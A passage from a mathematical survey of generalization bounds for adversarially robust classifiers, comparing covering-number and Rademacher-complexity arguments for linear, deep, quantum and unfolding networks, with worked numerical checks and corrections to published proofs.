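The simpler form is even worse when the input is larger than every hidden layer, because $h$ is the largest layer size, including the input. With CIFAR-10 images, $h$ becomes 3,072 and the factor rises from 11 to 66. Using the actual number of weights avoids most of this increase, because the network has only 3.7 million weights, while $Lh^2$ is 94 million.

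With one hidden layer and one output, $P=h(d+1)$, which is close to the $d(h+1)$ in the bound of Awasthi and colleagues. Their simpler argument, which uses a cover of a single radius, gives smaller numbers for deep networks too. Approximating each matrix to within $M_j/(L\sqrt n)$ gives

$$\mathfrak R_S(\tilde{\mathcal H})\le\frac A{\sqrt n}\left(1+\sqrt{2P\log(3L\sqrt n)}\right)$$

for a 1-Lipschitz loss. For the ten-layer network this is about $29A$, a tenth of the bound from Dudley's integral. As with one hidden layer, the integral's larger constant outweighs the logarithm of $n$ that it removes. Even the smaller bound is uninformative.

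A bound that counts parameters is loose even without hidden layers. For a linear classifier under an $\ell_2$ attack with $\|w\|_2\le M$, the earlier theorem bounds the ARC by $M(B+\varepsilon/2)/\sqrt n$. The weight-cover theorem with $L=1$ gives $24\sqrt{d\log3}\,M(B+\varepsilon)/\sqrt n$, which is more than 700 times as large for 784 pixels. The draft's remark that the method recovers the known linear bound is right, up to constants, for the one-dimensional functions it works through, but in $d$ dimensions covering the weights adds a factor of $\sqrt d$.

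Xiao and colleagues call their result "qualitatively comparable" to standard bounds in similar settings. The draft explains the comparison. In the bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, the factor

$$\left(\sum_{j=1}^L\left(\frac{b_j}{s_j}\right)^{2/3}\right)^{3/2}$$

lies between $L^{3/2}$ and $L^{3/2}h$, so its largest value is also proportional to the width. But that bound multiplies spectral norms $s_j$, and the new one multiplies Frobenius norms. The factor reaches $L^{3/2}h$ only if each matrix stretches all vectors equally, and the Frobenius norm of such an $h\times h$ matrix is $\sqrt h$ times its spectral norm. With nine hidden matrices of width 512, the product of the Frobenius norms is then over a trillion times the product of the spectral norms.

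A small change to the proof removes this disadvantage. The layer-by-layer argument uses the Frobenius norm only to limit how far a matrix can stretch a vector, which is what the spectral norm measures. The bound on the size of a cover holds for a ball in any norm, so we can replace every $M_j$ by a cap on the spectral norm and leave the rest of the theorem unchanged. In the earlier example of a ten-layer network with Frobenius norms of 3 and spectral norms of 2 in its nine hidden layers, the product falls from 59,049 to 1,536.

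The comparison is then fairer, but the width factor remains. In the standard bound, that factor is smaller for matrices that stretch only a few directions strongly. For a rank-one matrix, for instance, $b_j/s_j$ is at most $\sqrt h$. The weight-cover bound does not shrink for such matrices, because it depends on the number of weights, which is the same for every matrix of a given size.

A smaller cover of the same balls would not help much either. Comparing volumes shows that any cover of the ball for layer $j$ with radius $\delta_j$ needs at least $(M_j/\delta_j)^{h_jh_{j-1}}$ matrices, so the logarithm of the cover's size is still proportional to the number of weights. This doesn't mean that the ARC must grow with the width, because matrices that are far apart can produce nearly the same robust losses. The paper's lower bound has no factor of width or depth.

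Standard proofs use Maurey's sparsification lemma to avoid the dependence on width. The lemma approximates a matrix by an average of a few simple matrices that gives nearly the same outputs on a fixed set of inputs. The number of simple matrices depends on the required accuracy, and the width enters the cover only through a logarithm. But an attacker can choose an input outside the fixed set, where the approximation may be poor.

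In *Bridging the Gap*, Xiao and colleagues point out that covers of the weights cannot use sparsification. They also show that if every matrix has rank at most $k$, the factor $h$ improves to about $\sqrt{kh}$, because roughly $2kh$ numbers are enough to describe each matrix. With $k=10$ and $h=512$, this lowers the factor of 11 to about 1.5, ignoring constants. Removing the width from the bound for full-rank matrices requires uniform covers, which approximate each layer's outputs at every input the attacker could produce.

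## Deep networks and bounds that match the standard ones

Two refinements remove the explicit width factor from the bound for deep networks. Mustafa and colleagues extend their grid argument for linear classifiers, which makes the bound depend on the dimension of the attack. In *Bridging the Gap*, Xiao and colleagues use uniform covers to get a bound of the same form as Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky's bound for networks without an attacker. But it uses a larger norm of the weights, and for dense weight matrices it can be looser than a bound based on counting parameters.

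### A finite grid of perturbations

Mustafa and colleagues published their bound in July 2022, four months before the weight-cover bound appeared online. They too describe their result as the first for deep networks that applies to the robust loss itself, although they cite a 2021 version of the weight-cover paper.

For a given network and training example, the loss is a function of the perturbation $\delta$. If the losses of two networks differ by at most $\zeta$ at every allowed $\delta$, their maxima also differ by at most $\zeta$. A cover of the losses as functions of $\delta$ therefore also covers their maxima.

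Suppose that moving $\delta$ by a distance $t$ in $\ell_\infty$ norm changes the loss by at most $\tau t$. A grid of at most $(6\varepsilon\tau/\zeta)^d$ perturbations is enough to put every allowed $\delta$ within $\zeta/(2\tau)$ of a grid point. Moving to the nearest grid point then changes the loss by at most $\zeta/2$, so approximating the losses to within $\zeta/2$ at the grid points approximates them to within $\zeta$ everywhere.

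Adding every grid perturbation to every training example gives an enlarged sample of $n(6\varepsilon\tau/\zeta)^d$ inputs. These inputs are the same for every network, so the standard layer-by-layer proof works again. The approximation must be accurate at every input, because the average error over the grid could be small even if the error is large at the point the attacker picks. Antoine Ledent and colleagues had already built covers of this kind for deep networks. The logarithm of the cover's size grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs, so even such a large sample is usable.

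Let $s_j$ cap the spectral norm of $W_j$ and let $a_j$ cap the sum of the Euclidean lengths of its rows, with slightly different norms for the last layer. Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, the complexity term in the margin bound is then of order

$$\frac{L\,(B+\varepsilon\sqrt d)\,\sqrt d}{\gamma\sqrt n}\left(\prod_{j=1}^Ls_j\right)\left(\sum_{j=1}^L\Big(\frac{a_j}{s_j}\Big)^2\right)^{1/2},$$

up to logarithmic factors. The paper's stated assumption caps the Frobenius norms of the hidden layers by $a_j$. However, the covering lemma in its appendix needs the sum of the row lengths, which can be $\sqrt h$ times larger, so the formula above uses that sum.

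### The dimension of the attack

The formula contains $\sqrt d$ twice. As in the linear case, one factor is from the length of the largest perturbation and the other is from the logarithm of the grid's size. Mustafa and colleagues attribute the second to the complexity of the perturbation set, not to the dimension of the input. To compare their bound with earlier ones, they use matching norms for the input and the attack, which removes the first $\sqrt d$. They report that the bound then grows as $\sqrt d$ times the logarithm of the width, compared with $\sqrt{dh}$ for the one-hidden-layer bound of Awasthi and colleagues. The width can still enter through $a_j/s_j$, which is $h$ for an identity matrix.

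For CIFAR-10 images, even a coarse grid of ten values per pixel has $10^{3072}$ points. The grid alone raises the logarithm of the number of inputs from about 11 to about 7,080, and the square root of that logarithm from 3.3 to 84, which makes the bound roughly 26 times larger.

Xiao and colleagues read the same result as having an extra factor of at least $\sqrt{Ld}$ compared with the standard bound. The depth can enter through $\tau$, which for a network is

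$$\tau=\frac2\gamma\,m_1\sqrt{h_1}\prod_{j=2}^Ls_j,$$

where $m_1$ caps the $\ell_1$ norm of each row of the first matrix and $h_1$ is the width of the first hidden layer. If the spectral norms stay at some fixed value above 1, $\log\tau$ grows in proportion to $L$, and the logarithm of the grid's size grows like $Ld$. Mustafa and colleagues treat $\log\tau$ as a logarithmic factor and leave it out of their summary, so the two descriptions don't contradict each other.

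In practice, the factor $\sqrt L$ matters much less than $\sqrt d$. The proof uses grids with spacing as fine as order $1/n$, so the logarithm already includes $\log n$, which is about 11 for 50,000 examples. Nine layers of spectral norm 2 add only about 6. If the margin $\gamma$ grows with the network's outputs, it cancels part of that increase.

The grid is much smaller for attacks with few parameters. Mustafa and colleagues consider linear transformations of the image's coordinates, such as rotations and shears, which have four parameters. Ten values for each parameter give 10,000 grid points, which raise the square root of the logarithm by only about 36%. The bound then has no factor of $d$ outside the logarithms. Their proof assumes that the transformation increases the image's norm by at most a factor of four. This is reasonable for rotations, but their perturbation set can also include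 magnification, which could break the assumption by making one bright pixel fill the picture.

These results suggest that an additive attack should also loosen the bound less if the model first projects its input to $d'$ dimensions, with $\sqrt{d'}$ in place of $\sqrt d$. This follows immediately if the projection is chosen before training, because the grid can cover the projected perturbations. If the network learns the projection, each network may project onto a different subspace, and one low-dimensional grid can't cover the projected perturbations for all of them.

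Mustafa and colleagues also prove a faster rate for a smooth version of the margin loss. If the robust training loss is zero, their bound on the robust population risk shrinks like $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors. Its complexity term is proportional to the square of the ordinary one, with a large constant. Squaring makes a number smaller only when it is below 1, so the faster rate can't make an uninformative bound informative.

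### One set of matrices for every input

A uniform cover avoids the grid. Suppose the entrywise $\ell_1$ norm $\|W\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $W$, is at most $b$. Maurey's sampling argument approximates $W$ by a random sparse matrix and shows that some outcome of the sampling is accurate.

Let $E_{ij}$ be the matrix with a 1 in row $i$ and column $j$ and zeros elsewhere. For each position $(i,j)$, we draw $\operatorname{sign}(W_{ij})E_{ij}$ with probability $|W_{ij}|/b$. If these probabilities add up to less than 1, we split the remainder equally between $E_{11}$ and $-E_{11}$, which cancel on average. We take $k$ independent samples this way and let $\hat W$ be $b$ times their average.

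The expected value of $\hat W$ is $W$. Each recorded matrix has Frobenius norm 1, so after multiplication by $b$ its mean squared distance from $W$ is at most $b^2$. Averaging $k$ independent draws divides this by $k$:

$$\mathbb E\,\|\hat W-W\|_F^2\le\frac{b^2}k.$$

At least one outcome is no worse than the average, so there is a matrix $\hat W$ with at most $k$ nonzero entries and $\|\hat W-W\|_F\le b/\sqrt k$. For every input $z$, it satisfies

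$$\|Wz-\hat Wz\|_2\le\frac b{\sqrt k}\,\|z\|_2.$$

If no layer, including the input, has more than $h$ units, each draw has at most $2h^2$ possible results. The same list of at most $(2h^2)^k$ sparse matrices therefore works for every $W$ with $\|W\|_1\le b$ and every $z$. The logarithm of the list's size is at most $k\log(2h^2)$, which contains the width only inside the logarithm.

The number of draws depends strongly on $b$. If $W$ has spectral norm 1 and $b=5$, reducing the error to 10% of the input's length takes 2,500 draws. For the $512\times512$ identity matrix, $b=512$ and the same accuracy takes 26 million draws, a hundred times the number of entries in the matrix.

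For the attack, $\hat W$ must be chosen before the input is known. The layer-by-layer lemma in *Bridging the Gap* selects the approximating matrix for a particular intermediate adversarial example, but that example can itself depend on the matrix selected. The argument above avoids this circularity by choosing $\hat W$ by its Frobenius distance from $W$, without reference to any input, and the size of the cover stays the same.

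The uniform cover requires the entrywise $\ell_1$ norm, whereas the published bound of Bartlett and colleagues uses the sum of the row lengths. Their earlier preprint used the $\ell_1$ norm, and they call the change a strict improvement because the $\ell_1$ norm can be up to $\sqrt d$ times larger. Their sampling argument rescales each feature by its size on the training sample, so its matrices depend on the sample. *Bridging the Gap* therefore matches the preprint's bound rather than the published one.

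A uniform cover cannot close this gap. Suppose $W$ is a single row $w$ with $\|w\|_2\le1$. To approximate $\langle w,z\rangle$ to within $\zeta$ for every $z$ of length 1, a vector must lie within Euclidean distance $\zeta$ of $w$. Covering the whole ball then takes at least $(1/\zeta)^d$ vectors, so the logarithm of the cover's size grows in proportion to $d$. This dependence on $d$ comes from the method, since the exact result for $\ell_2$-bounded linear classifiers under $\ell_2$ attacks has no such factor.

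### From one layer to the whole network

Let $s_j$ cap the spectral norm of $W_j$ and $b_j$ its entrywise $\ell_1$ norm, and assume 1-Lipschitz activations. Every attacked input has Euclidean length at most

$$B_\varepsilon=B+\varepsilon\max\big(1,d^{\frac12-\frac1r}\big),$$

which is $B+\varepsilon\sqrt d$ under $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Write $A=B_\varepsilon\prod_js_j$ for the largest possible output.

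A sampled matrix may have a spectral norm above $s_j$, so we replace each matrix in the list that approximates a member of the class with that member. This at most doubles the error, so approximating $W_j$ to within $\delta_j$ in Frobenius norm takes $k_j=4b_j^2/\delta_j^2$ draws, rounded up.

Now replace the matrices of the network one at a time, as in the weight-cover proof. At any attacked input, all the replacements together change the output by at most

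$$A\sum_{j=1}^L\frac{\delta_j}{s_j}.$$

It remains to divide a total error of $\zeta$ among the layers. If layer $j$ may contribute $t_j$, then $\delta_j=t_js_j/A$ and

$$k_j=\frac{4A^2}{t_j^2}\left(\frac{b_j}{s_j}\right)^2.$$

The total number of draws is smallest when $t_j$ is proportional to $(b_j/s_j)^{2/3}$. Substituting this choice gives, for a network with one output and a 1-Lipschitz loss,

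$$\log N(\zeta)\le\frac{5A^2}{\zeta^2}\left(\sum_{j=1}^L\Big(\frac{b_j}{s_j}\Big)^{2/3}\right)^3\log(2h^2)\qquad\text{for }\zeta\le A.$$

The constant is 5 instead of 4 to allow for rounding up.

The covering bound printed as Theorem 8 of *Bridging the Gap* differs from the version above in its exponents on the product and the sum, and it omits a factor of $n$. It doesn't lead to the paper's Theorem 1. The version above does, and it has the same squared product (inside $A^2$) and cubed sum as the bound of Bartlett and colleagues. Their formula includes the factor $n$ because they add squared errors over the sample instead of averaging them. The proof in *Bridging the Gap* also divides the error among the layers incorrectly. Only the layers after layer $j$ amplify an error made at layer $j$, so the error allowed there should depend on the norms of those later layers.

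Because $\log N(\zeta)$ grows like $1/\zeta^2$, Dudley's integral adds only a logarithm. Stopping it at $\zeta=A/\sqrt n$ gives

$$\mathfrak R_S(\tilde{\mathcal H})\le\frac A{\sqrt n}\left[4+14\,\log n\,\sqrt{\log(2h^2)}\left(\sum_{j=1}^L\Big(\frac{b_j}{s_j}\Big)^{2/3}\right)^{3/2}\right].$$

With $K$ classes and the ramp loss, the argument changes only by a factor of $2/\gamma$. Up to constants and logarithms, this is the final bound of Xiao and colleagues:

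$$\frac{B_\varepsilon}{\gamma\sqrt n}\left(\prod_{j=1}^Ls_j\right)\left(\sum_{j=1}^L\Big(\frac{b_j}{s_j}\Big)^{2/3}\right)^{3/2}.$$

The attack appears only in $B_\varepsilon$, so it raises this bound by the same fraction as the bound for an $\ell_2$-bounded linear classifier.

### Sparse and dense weight matrices

The bound has no explicit width factor, but $b_j/s_j$ can be larger than the width. The table below gives this ratio for three kinds of $h\times h$ matrix; the calculation is not in the paper. The last column replaces $b_j$ with the sum of the row lengths, as in the published standard bound.

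| Matrix | Entrywise $\ell_1$ norm divided by spectral norm | The same for $h=512$ | Sum of row lengths divided by spectral norm, $h=512$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One nonzero entry | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Identity | $h$ | 512 | 512 |
| Independent Gaussian entries | about $0.4h^{3/2}$ | about 4,600 | about 256 |

The Gaussian matrix has standard normal entries with an average absolute value of about 0.8, so their absolute values add up to about $0.8h^2$, while the spectral norm is about $2\sqrt h$. At this width, the $\ell_1$ version of the bound is therefore about 18 times larger than the version with row lengths.

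For $L$ layers of equal width, the spectral-norm version of the weight-cover bound has a factor of about $h\sqrt L$, leaving out constants and logarithms. If every layer has the same ratio $b/s$, the uniform cover gives $L^{3/2}\,b/s$ instead. The uniform cover is therefore better only when

$$\frac bs<\frac hL.$$

With ten layers of width 512, the threshold is 51. The uniform cover's factor is about 51 times smaller than the weight cover's for matrices with one nonzero entry, but 10 times larger for identity matrices and about 90 times larger for Gaussian matrices. Networks usually start training from dense random weights, so the weight cover, which depends on the parameter count, may well give the smaller bound.

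Maurey's argument also works for $W_j-W_j^0$, where $W_j^0$ is a fixed reference matrix, such as the initial weight matrix. With that choice, $b_j$ only has to cap the $\ell_1$ norm of the change during training. This makes the bound much smaller if training changes few weights, or changes them all very little.

Constants also matter at realistic sample sizes. With 50,000 examples and ten layers of width 512, the explicit bound is about $78A$ even if every matrix has a single nonzero entry, so it is uninformative.

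Bartlett and colleagues report that the choice between the $\ell_1$ norm, the row lengths and the Frobenius norm made a negligible difference in their experiments, which compared the distributions of normalized margins, for example for AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10 with real and with random labels. A factor that multiplies the complexity of both networks equally would rescale both distributions without changing their order, so the comparison can give the same result even if one norm gives a much larger bound than another.

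### A single linear layer

A second calculation checks the uniform-cover bound on linear classifiers with $\|w\|_1\le M$ under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, where the exact answer is known. With one layer, $s_1$ cancels and the bound becomes $M(B+\varepsilon\sqrt d)/\sqrt n$, up to constants and logarithms. The exact attack term is at most $\varepsilon M/(2\sqrt n)$. For $d=784$, $\varepsilon=0.1$, $M=1$ and $n=10{,}000$, the attack term in the uniform-cover bound is 0.028, ignoring constants and logarithms, while the exact term is at most 0.0005.

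The extra factor of $\sqrt d$ comes from measuring inputs by their total length. Arrange the training inputs as the columns of a matrix, so that each row contains the values of one feature across the sample. For a fixed sample, each draw in Maurey's argument selects one of these rows. The root-mean-square error of $\hat w$ is then at most

$$\frac M{\sqrt k}\,\max_j\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nx_{ij}^2\right)^{1/2},$$

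which depends only on the largest feature row. The uniform cover uses $\|w-\hat w\|_2\|x\|_2$ instead, which adds up all the features. Changing every pixel by $\varepsilon$ raises the root-mean-square size of a feature row by at most $\varepsilon$, but it can raise the length of the whole input by $\varepsilon\sqrt d$.

One cannot simply put the smaller measure into the uniform cover, because the attacked input may depend on $\hat w$. The attacker can make the outputs of $w$ and $\hat w$ move apart by $\varepsilon\|w-\hat w\|_1$. If $w$ spreads a total weight of $M$ evenly over $d$ pixels and $\hat w$ uses at most $k$ of them, then

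$$\varepsilon\|w-\hat w\|_1\ge2\varepsilon M\left(1-\frac kd\right),$$

which stays close to $2\varepsilon M$ until $k$ is a sizeable fraction of $d$.

For a linear classifier, the exact formula for the worst-case margin solves this problem by subtracting $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ from the unattacked margin. If the draws have probabilities $|w_j|/\|w\|_1$ and their average is multiplied by $\|w\|_1$, repeated draws of one coordinate have the same sign, so $\hat w$ has the same $\ell_1$ norm as $w$. The attack then lowers both margins equally, and only the error on the unattacked sample remains. Covering the possible values of $\|w\|_1$ takes a one-dimensional grid, which adds a logarithm. This argument does not extend to networks with hidden layers because they have no such formula.

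### Other kinds of model

The covering argument is simplest when training changes only the last layer. *Robust Feature Learning for Multi-Index Models in High Dimensions* (2024) studies two-layer networks on data whose labels depend on a few directions in the input. Its generalization bound fixes the first layer and covers the output weights using Maurey's lemma. This cover also gives a cover of the robust losses, without an induction over layers.

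Uniform covers also work for some softer versions of the robust loss. Wang, Gao and Xie (2024), in *Regularization for Adversarial Robust Learning*, replace the maximum with a quantity that is easier to optimize. One of their examples is

$$\eta\log\mathbb E_{x'}\exp\left(\frac{\ell(f(x'),y)}\eta\right),$$

where $x'$ is uniformly distributed over the perturbation set. As $\eta$ approaches zero, this approaches the robust loss for a continuous loss function. If two networks have losses within $\zeta$ of each other at every allowed input, their soft losses also differ by at most $\zeta$. A cover that is accurate throughout the perturbation set therefore serves both.

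Quantum classifiers need a different argument. They encode an input $x$ as a quantum state, described by a $D\times D$ positive semidefinite matrix $\varrho(x)$ with trace 1, and predict the sign of $\mathrm{Tr}(A\varrho(x))$, where the matrix $A$ is learned in training. *On the Generalization of Adversarially Trained Quantum Classifiers* (Georgiou, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) caps a Schatten norm of $A$, which is an $\ell_p$ norm of its singular values.

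An attacker who perturbs the quantum state faces a classifier that is linear in $\varrho$. But the perturbed matrix must still be a valid state, so the formula for linear classifiers can fail. An earlier paper by the same group avoided this by requiring every eigenvalue of $\varrho(x)$ to exceed $\varepsilon$. The newer paper uses covering numbers to drop the requirement. If the attack uses an $\ell_r$-type Schatten norm and $b$ caps the $\ell_p$-type norm of $A$, the attack adds at most a term of order

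$$\frac{\varepsilon bD\max\big(1,D^{1-\frac1r-\frac1p}\big)}{\sqrt n}.$$

This is the attack term of the linear theorem, with $D$ in place of $d$, multiplied by another factor of $D$. The number of parameters would explain the extra factor, since $A$ has $D^2$ real parameters and the bound takes a square root. For ten quantum bits (qubits), $D$ is 1,024.

An attacker can also change $x$ before the encoding. The classifier is usually nonlinear in $x$, so the worst case again has no simple formula. If the encoding writes the normalized entries of $x$ directly into the state, the paper's bound on the added complexity grows at least linearly with $d$. If each feature instead rotates its own qubit, the paper states that the added complexity decays exponentially with $d$, at the rate $(2\varepsilon)^dLb/\sqrt n$ for $\ell_\infty$ attacks and $L$ repetitions of the encoding.

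A small example conflicts with that rate. It has two training points at $x=0$ with opposite labels, and $b$ is the upper bound on the largest singular value of $A$. One permitted classifier outputs $b$ everywhere, and another uses only the first qubit and outputs $b\sin(2x_1)$.

When the random signs differ, the constant classifier or its negative gives the largest possible sum, $2b$, with or without an attack. When both signs are positive, the supremum is 0 with or without an attack. When both are negative, the second classifier's two outputs cancel without an attack, but sum to $2b\sin(2\varepsilon)$ under attack. The attack therefore raises the complexity by at least $\frac b4\sin(2\varepsilon)$ for any number of features. For $\varepsilon=0.1$ this is $0.05b$, while the stated rate with ten features and $L=1$ is less than $10^{-7}b$. The rate can hold for all samples only if it omits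 a constant that grows exponentially with $d$.

Kouni (2025), in *Adversarial Generalization of Unfolding (Model-based) Networks*, studies networks whose layers are the steps of an iterative algorithm for reconstructing a signal from a few noisy measurements. All $L$ layers share one $N\times d$ weight matrix. The attack is a single gradient step of Euclidean length $\varepsilon$. As in the earlier work on one-step attacks, the proof assumes the gradient's norm never falls below some positive constant, and the result does not cover stronger attacks.

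Kouni first proves that the attacked output is a Lipschitz function of the shared matrix, and then covers the matrix by counting its $Nd$ entries. The Lipschitz constant grows exponentially with $L$ and linearly with $\varepsilon$, but only its logarithm enters the bound. Kouni summarizes the result as

$$\sqrt{\frac{NL\log(1+\varepsilon)}n}.$$

This expression is zero when $\varepsilon=0$, but a network still has a generalization gap without an attacker. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the rate should be $\sqrt{N(L+\log(1+\varepsilon))/n}$, treating the other quantities as constants. For ten layers, raising $\varepsilon$ from 0.01 to 1 increases this bound by about 3%. In Kouni's experiments on CIFAR-10 images, the measured gap of a ten-layer network rose more than sixfold over the same range, from $0.18\times10^{-4}$ to $1.16\times10^{-4}$. Kouni takes this growth as support for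 the theory, but the corrected rate does not predict such a large increase.

Kouni's bound also avoids the product of norms over the layers, mainly because it treats the largest output as a constant. The same idea improves the weight-cover bound for classification. The ramp loss never exceeds 1, so Dudley's integral can stop there, and for a network with $P$ weights the ARC is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{P\log(3LA/\gamma)}n}.$$

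The product of the norms now appears only inside the logarithm, as part of $A$. But the bound still requires more examples than weights, a condition most networks in use don't meet.

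## Lower bounds and the tightness of the upper bounds

An upper bound on the ARC can overstate the robust gap of a trained network for three reasons. The bound may exceed the ARC of its class, the ARC may exceed the largest robust gap in the class, and that largest gap may exceed the gap of the trained network. Lower bounds on the ARC help test only the first. For deep networks, they show that some factors in the upper bounds are necessary, but not whether the dependence on width and depth is.

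### From the complexity back to the gap

An argument called desymmetrization shows when a large complexity forces a large gap. Let $\mathcal H$ be a class of losses with values in $[0,C]$, and write $R(h)$ and $R_n(h)$ for the population and sample averages of $h$. Since $R(h)$ is the expected loss on a fresh example $z_i'$, Jensen's inequality gives

$$\mathbb E\sup_h\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\big(h(z_i)-R(h)\big)\le\mathbb E\sup_h\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\big(h(z_i)-h(z_i')\big).$$

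Swapping $z_i$ and $z_i'$ has the same effect as flipping $\sigma_i$, so we can drop the signs on the right. What remains is the difference between two sample averages, and each of them differs from $R(h)$ by one generalization gap. On the left, restoring the term $R(h)\cdot\frac1n\sum_i\sigma_i$ costs at most $C/(2\sqrt n)$ on average. Hence

$$\mathbb E\,\mathfrak R_S(\mathcal H)\le\mathbb E\sup_h\big(R(h)-R_n(h)\big)+\mathbb E\sup_h\big(R_n(h)-R(h)\big)+\frac C{2\sqrt n}.$$

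If the complexity is well above $C/\sqrt n$, the largest absolute gap between test and training loss is at least about half the complexity. Yin and colleagues cite this argument, without proof, for the stronger claim that the complexity bounds from below the largest excess of test loss over training loss. That claim can fail for the class of all classifiers that err at no more than $n$ points, when the training inputs are more than $\varepsilon$ apart. For any choice of signs, some classifier in this class errs robustly on exactly the training examples with positive signs, so the ARC is $1/2$. But if the perturbation sets around any $n$ points have negligible total probability, every classifier in the class has a robust test error close to zero, so its test loss cannot exceed its training loss by more than a negligible amount.

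The term $C/(2\sqrt n)$ is also needed. A class containing only the constant losses 0 and $C$ has no generalization gap, yet its complexity is about $0.4C/\sqrt n$, because the supremum over the class is positive whenever positive signs outnumber negative ones and zero otherwise.

The attack term for linear classifiers arises in the same way. An $\ell_\infty$ attack lowers every margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, so it doesn't change the gap between the population and sample averages of the margin, although it adds up to $\varepsilon Md^{1/q}/(2\sqrt n)$ to the complexity. With a ramp loss, the shift in margins can change the gap in average loss. But contraction gives only upper bounds, so a lower bound on the complexity of the margins doesn't imply one for the losses.

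In fact, the ramp loss can largely avoid the dimension factor. We can cover the unattacked margins as usual and add a one-dimensional grid for the penalty. With $a=\varepsilon Md^{1/q}/\gamma$, the attack then adds at most

$$\frac{12\sqrt{1+\log(1+a)}}{\sqrt n}$$

to Dudley's bound, compared with $a/(2\sqrt n)$ from contraction. The new term is smaller once $a$ exceeds about 54, though the rest of the bound picks up a logarithm of $n$. The "unavoidable dimension dependence" that Yin and colleagues proved is a property of the worst-case margins, and it need not hold for the robust ramp loss.

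### Linear functions inside a ReLU network

The lower bound of Yin and colleagues for deep networks also concerns worst-case margins. It covers ReLU networks whose spectral norms have a product of at most $r$. For some universal constant $c>0$ and every sample, under an $\ell_\infty$ attack,

$$\mathfrak R_S(\tilde{\mathcal F})\ge cr\left(\frac{\|X\|_F}n+\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac dn}\right),$$

where $X$ is the matrix of training inputs. If every input has Euclidean length $B$, the first term is $B/\sqrt n$.

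The proof finds linear functions inside the class. A ReLU network can compute $\langle w,x\rangle$ as

$$\langle w,x\rangle=(\langle w,x\rangle)_+-(-\langle w,x\rangle)_+.$$

The first layer has rows $w$ and $-w$, with spectral norm $\sqrt2\,\|w\|_2$, and the last layer has weights 1 and $-1$, with spectral norm $\sqrt2$. Any layers in between can be identity matrices, since ReLU leaves nonnegative numbers unchanged. The product of the norms is $2\|w\|_2$, so the class contains every linear function with $\|w\|_2\le r/2$.

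These networks are linear everywhere, so their worst-case margins are those of linear classifiers. The linear theorem then gives two lower bounds, the standard complexity and the attack term. The standard complexity is at least $r\|X\|_F/(2\sqrt2\,n)$ by Khintchine's inequality for vectors, and the attack term is at least $r\varepsilon\sqrt d/(4\sqrt{2n})$. The larger of two numbers is at least half their sum, which proves the theorem with $c=1/(8\sqrt2)\approx0.09$.

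### A lower bound from two networks

Xiao and colleagues cap the Frobenius norms instead. They state that for some activation function and some data set, the complexity of the worst-case margins is at least of order

$$\frac{(B+\varepsilon)\prod_{j=1}^LM_j}{\sqrt n},$$

with $B$ measured in the attacker's norm $\ell_r$. Their proof uses the identity activation, which makes the whole network linear. The first matrix has $w$ as its only nonzero row, and each later matrix has a single nonzero entry, $M_j$. Every training input has equal entries.

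The result also holds for ReLU, using a single path through the network. Repeating the construction with $w$ and $-w$ would weaken the lower bound by a factor of $\sqrt2$ per layer, or 32 for ten layers, because a $2\times2$ identity matrix has Frobenius norm $\sqrt2$. Let every input be the same vector with equal positive entries, and let $w$ have equal positive entries and length $M_1$. Let the networks $f$ and $-f$ differ only in the sign of the last weight. If $\varepsilon\le B$, no attack can make $\langle w,x'\rangle$ negative, so both networks act as linear functions on all attacked inputs.

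For $r\ge2$, let $D=d^{1/2-1/r}$ and $M=\prod_jM_j$. The two worst-case margins are $\pm yMDB-\varepsilon MD$, so for given signs the better network reaches

$$MDB\left|\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_iy_i\right|-\varepsilon MD\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i.$$

The second term averages to zero. Khintchine's inequality then gives

$$\mathfrak R_S(\tilde{\mathcal F})\ge\frac{DB\prod_{j=1}^LM_j}{\sqrt{2n}}.$$

Since $B$ is at least half of $B+\varepsilon$, this implies the stated theorem, with the factor $D$ that appears in the paper's appendix but not in its main text. The sum $B+\varepsilon$ is misleading because, for $\varepsilon\le B$, the attack contributes nothing to this lower bound, and writing $B+\varepsilon$ instead of $B$ changes the bound by at most a factor of two.

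The data set is also degenerate. If the labels agree as well, and the population consists of this one example, every network's training loss equals its test loss, yet the lower bound on the complexity is unchanged.

Inputs with equal entries work only when $r\ge2$. Under an $\ell_1$ attack, an input with equal entries and $\ell_1$ norm $B$ has Euclidean length $B/\sqrt d$, so the published proof loses a factor of $\sqrt d$. Using inputs with one nonzero entry fixes the proof, with $D=1$. These inputs also work for the version of the theorem that bounds the $\ell_1$ norm of each row, where inputs with equal entries work only under $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

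A lower bound proved using only two networks cannot show how complexity depends on width or depth. If their outputs are at most $A$ in absolute value, the class of two functions has Rademacher complexity at most $1.2A/\sqrt n$, however large the networks are. Lower bounds proved by embedding linear functions in the network class have the same limitation.

### The bounds side by side

The table below compares lower and upper bounds under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, omitting constants, logarithms and the common factor $1/\sqrt n$. Here $B$ is the Euclidean length of the inputs, $B_\infty$ is their largest pixel value, and $B_\varepsilon=B+\varepsilon\sqrt d$. The first three lower bounds hold for every sample. The others come from the two-network argument and hold for at least one sample, provided the attack is small enough for the argument to apply.

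| Class | Caps on the weights | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Euclidean norm $M$ | $MB_\varepsilon$ | $MB_\varepsilon$ |
| One hidden layer | Output weights: $\ell_1$ norm $\Lambda$; each neuron: Euclidean norm $M$ | $\Lambda MB_\varepsilon$ | $\Lambda MB_\varepsilon\sqrt{dh}$ |
| $L$ layers | Spectral norms $s_j$ | $B_\varepsilon\prod_js_j$ | $B_\varepsilon\,h\sqrt L\prod_js_j$ |
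| $L$ layers | Frobenius norms $M_j$ | $B_\varepsilon\prod_jM_j$ | $B_\varepsilon\,h\sqrt L\prod_jM_j$ |
| $L$ layers | $\ell_1$ norm of each row $M_j$ | $(B_\infty+\varepsilon)\prod_jM_j$ | $(B_\infty+\varepsilon)\,h\sqrt L\prod_jM_j$ |
| $L$ layers | Spectral norms $s_j$; sums of row lengths $a_j$ | $B\prod_js_j$ | $B_\varepsilon L\sqrt d\,\prod_js_j\,\big(\sum_j(a_j/s_j)^2\big)^{1/2}$ |
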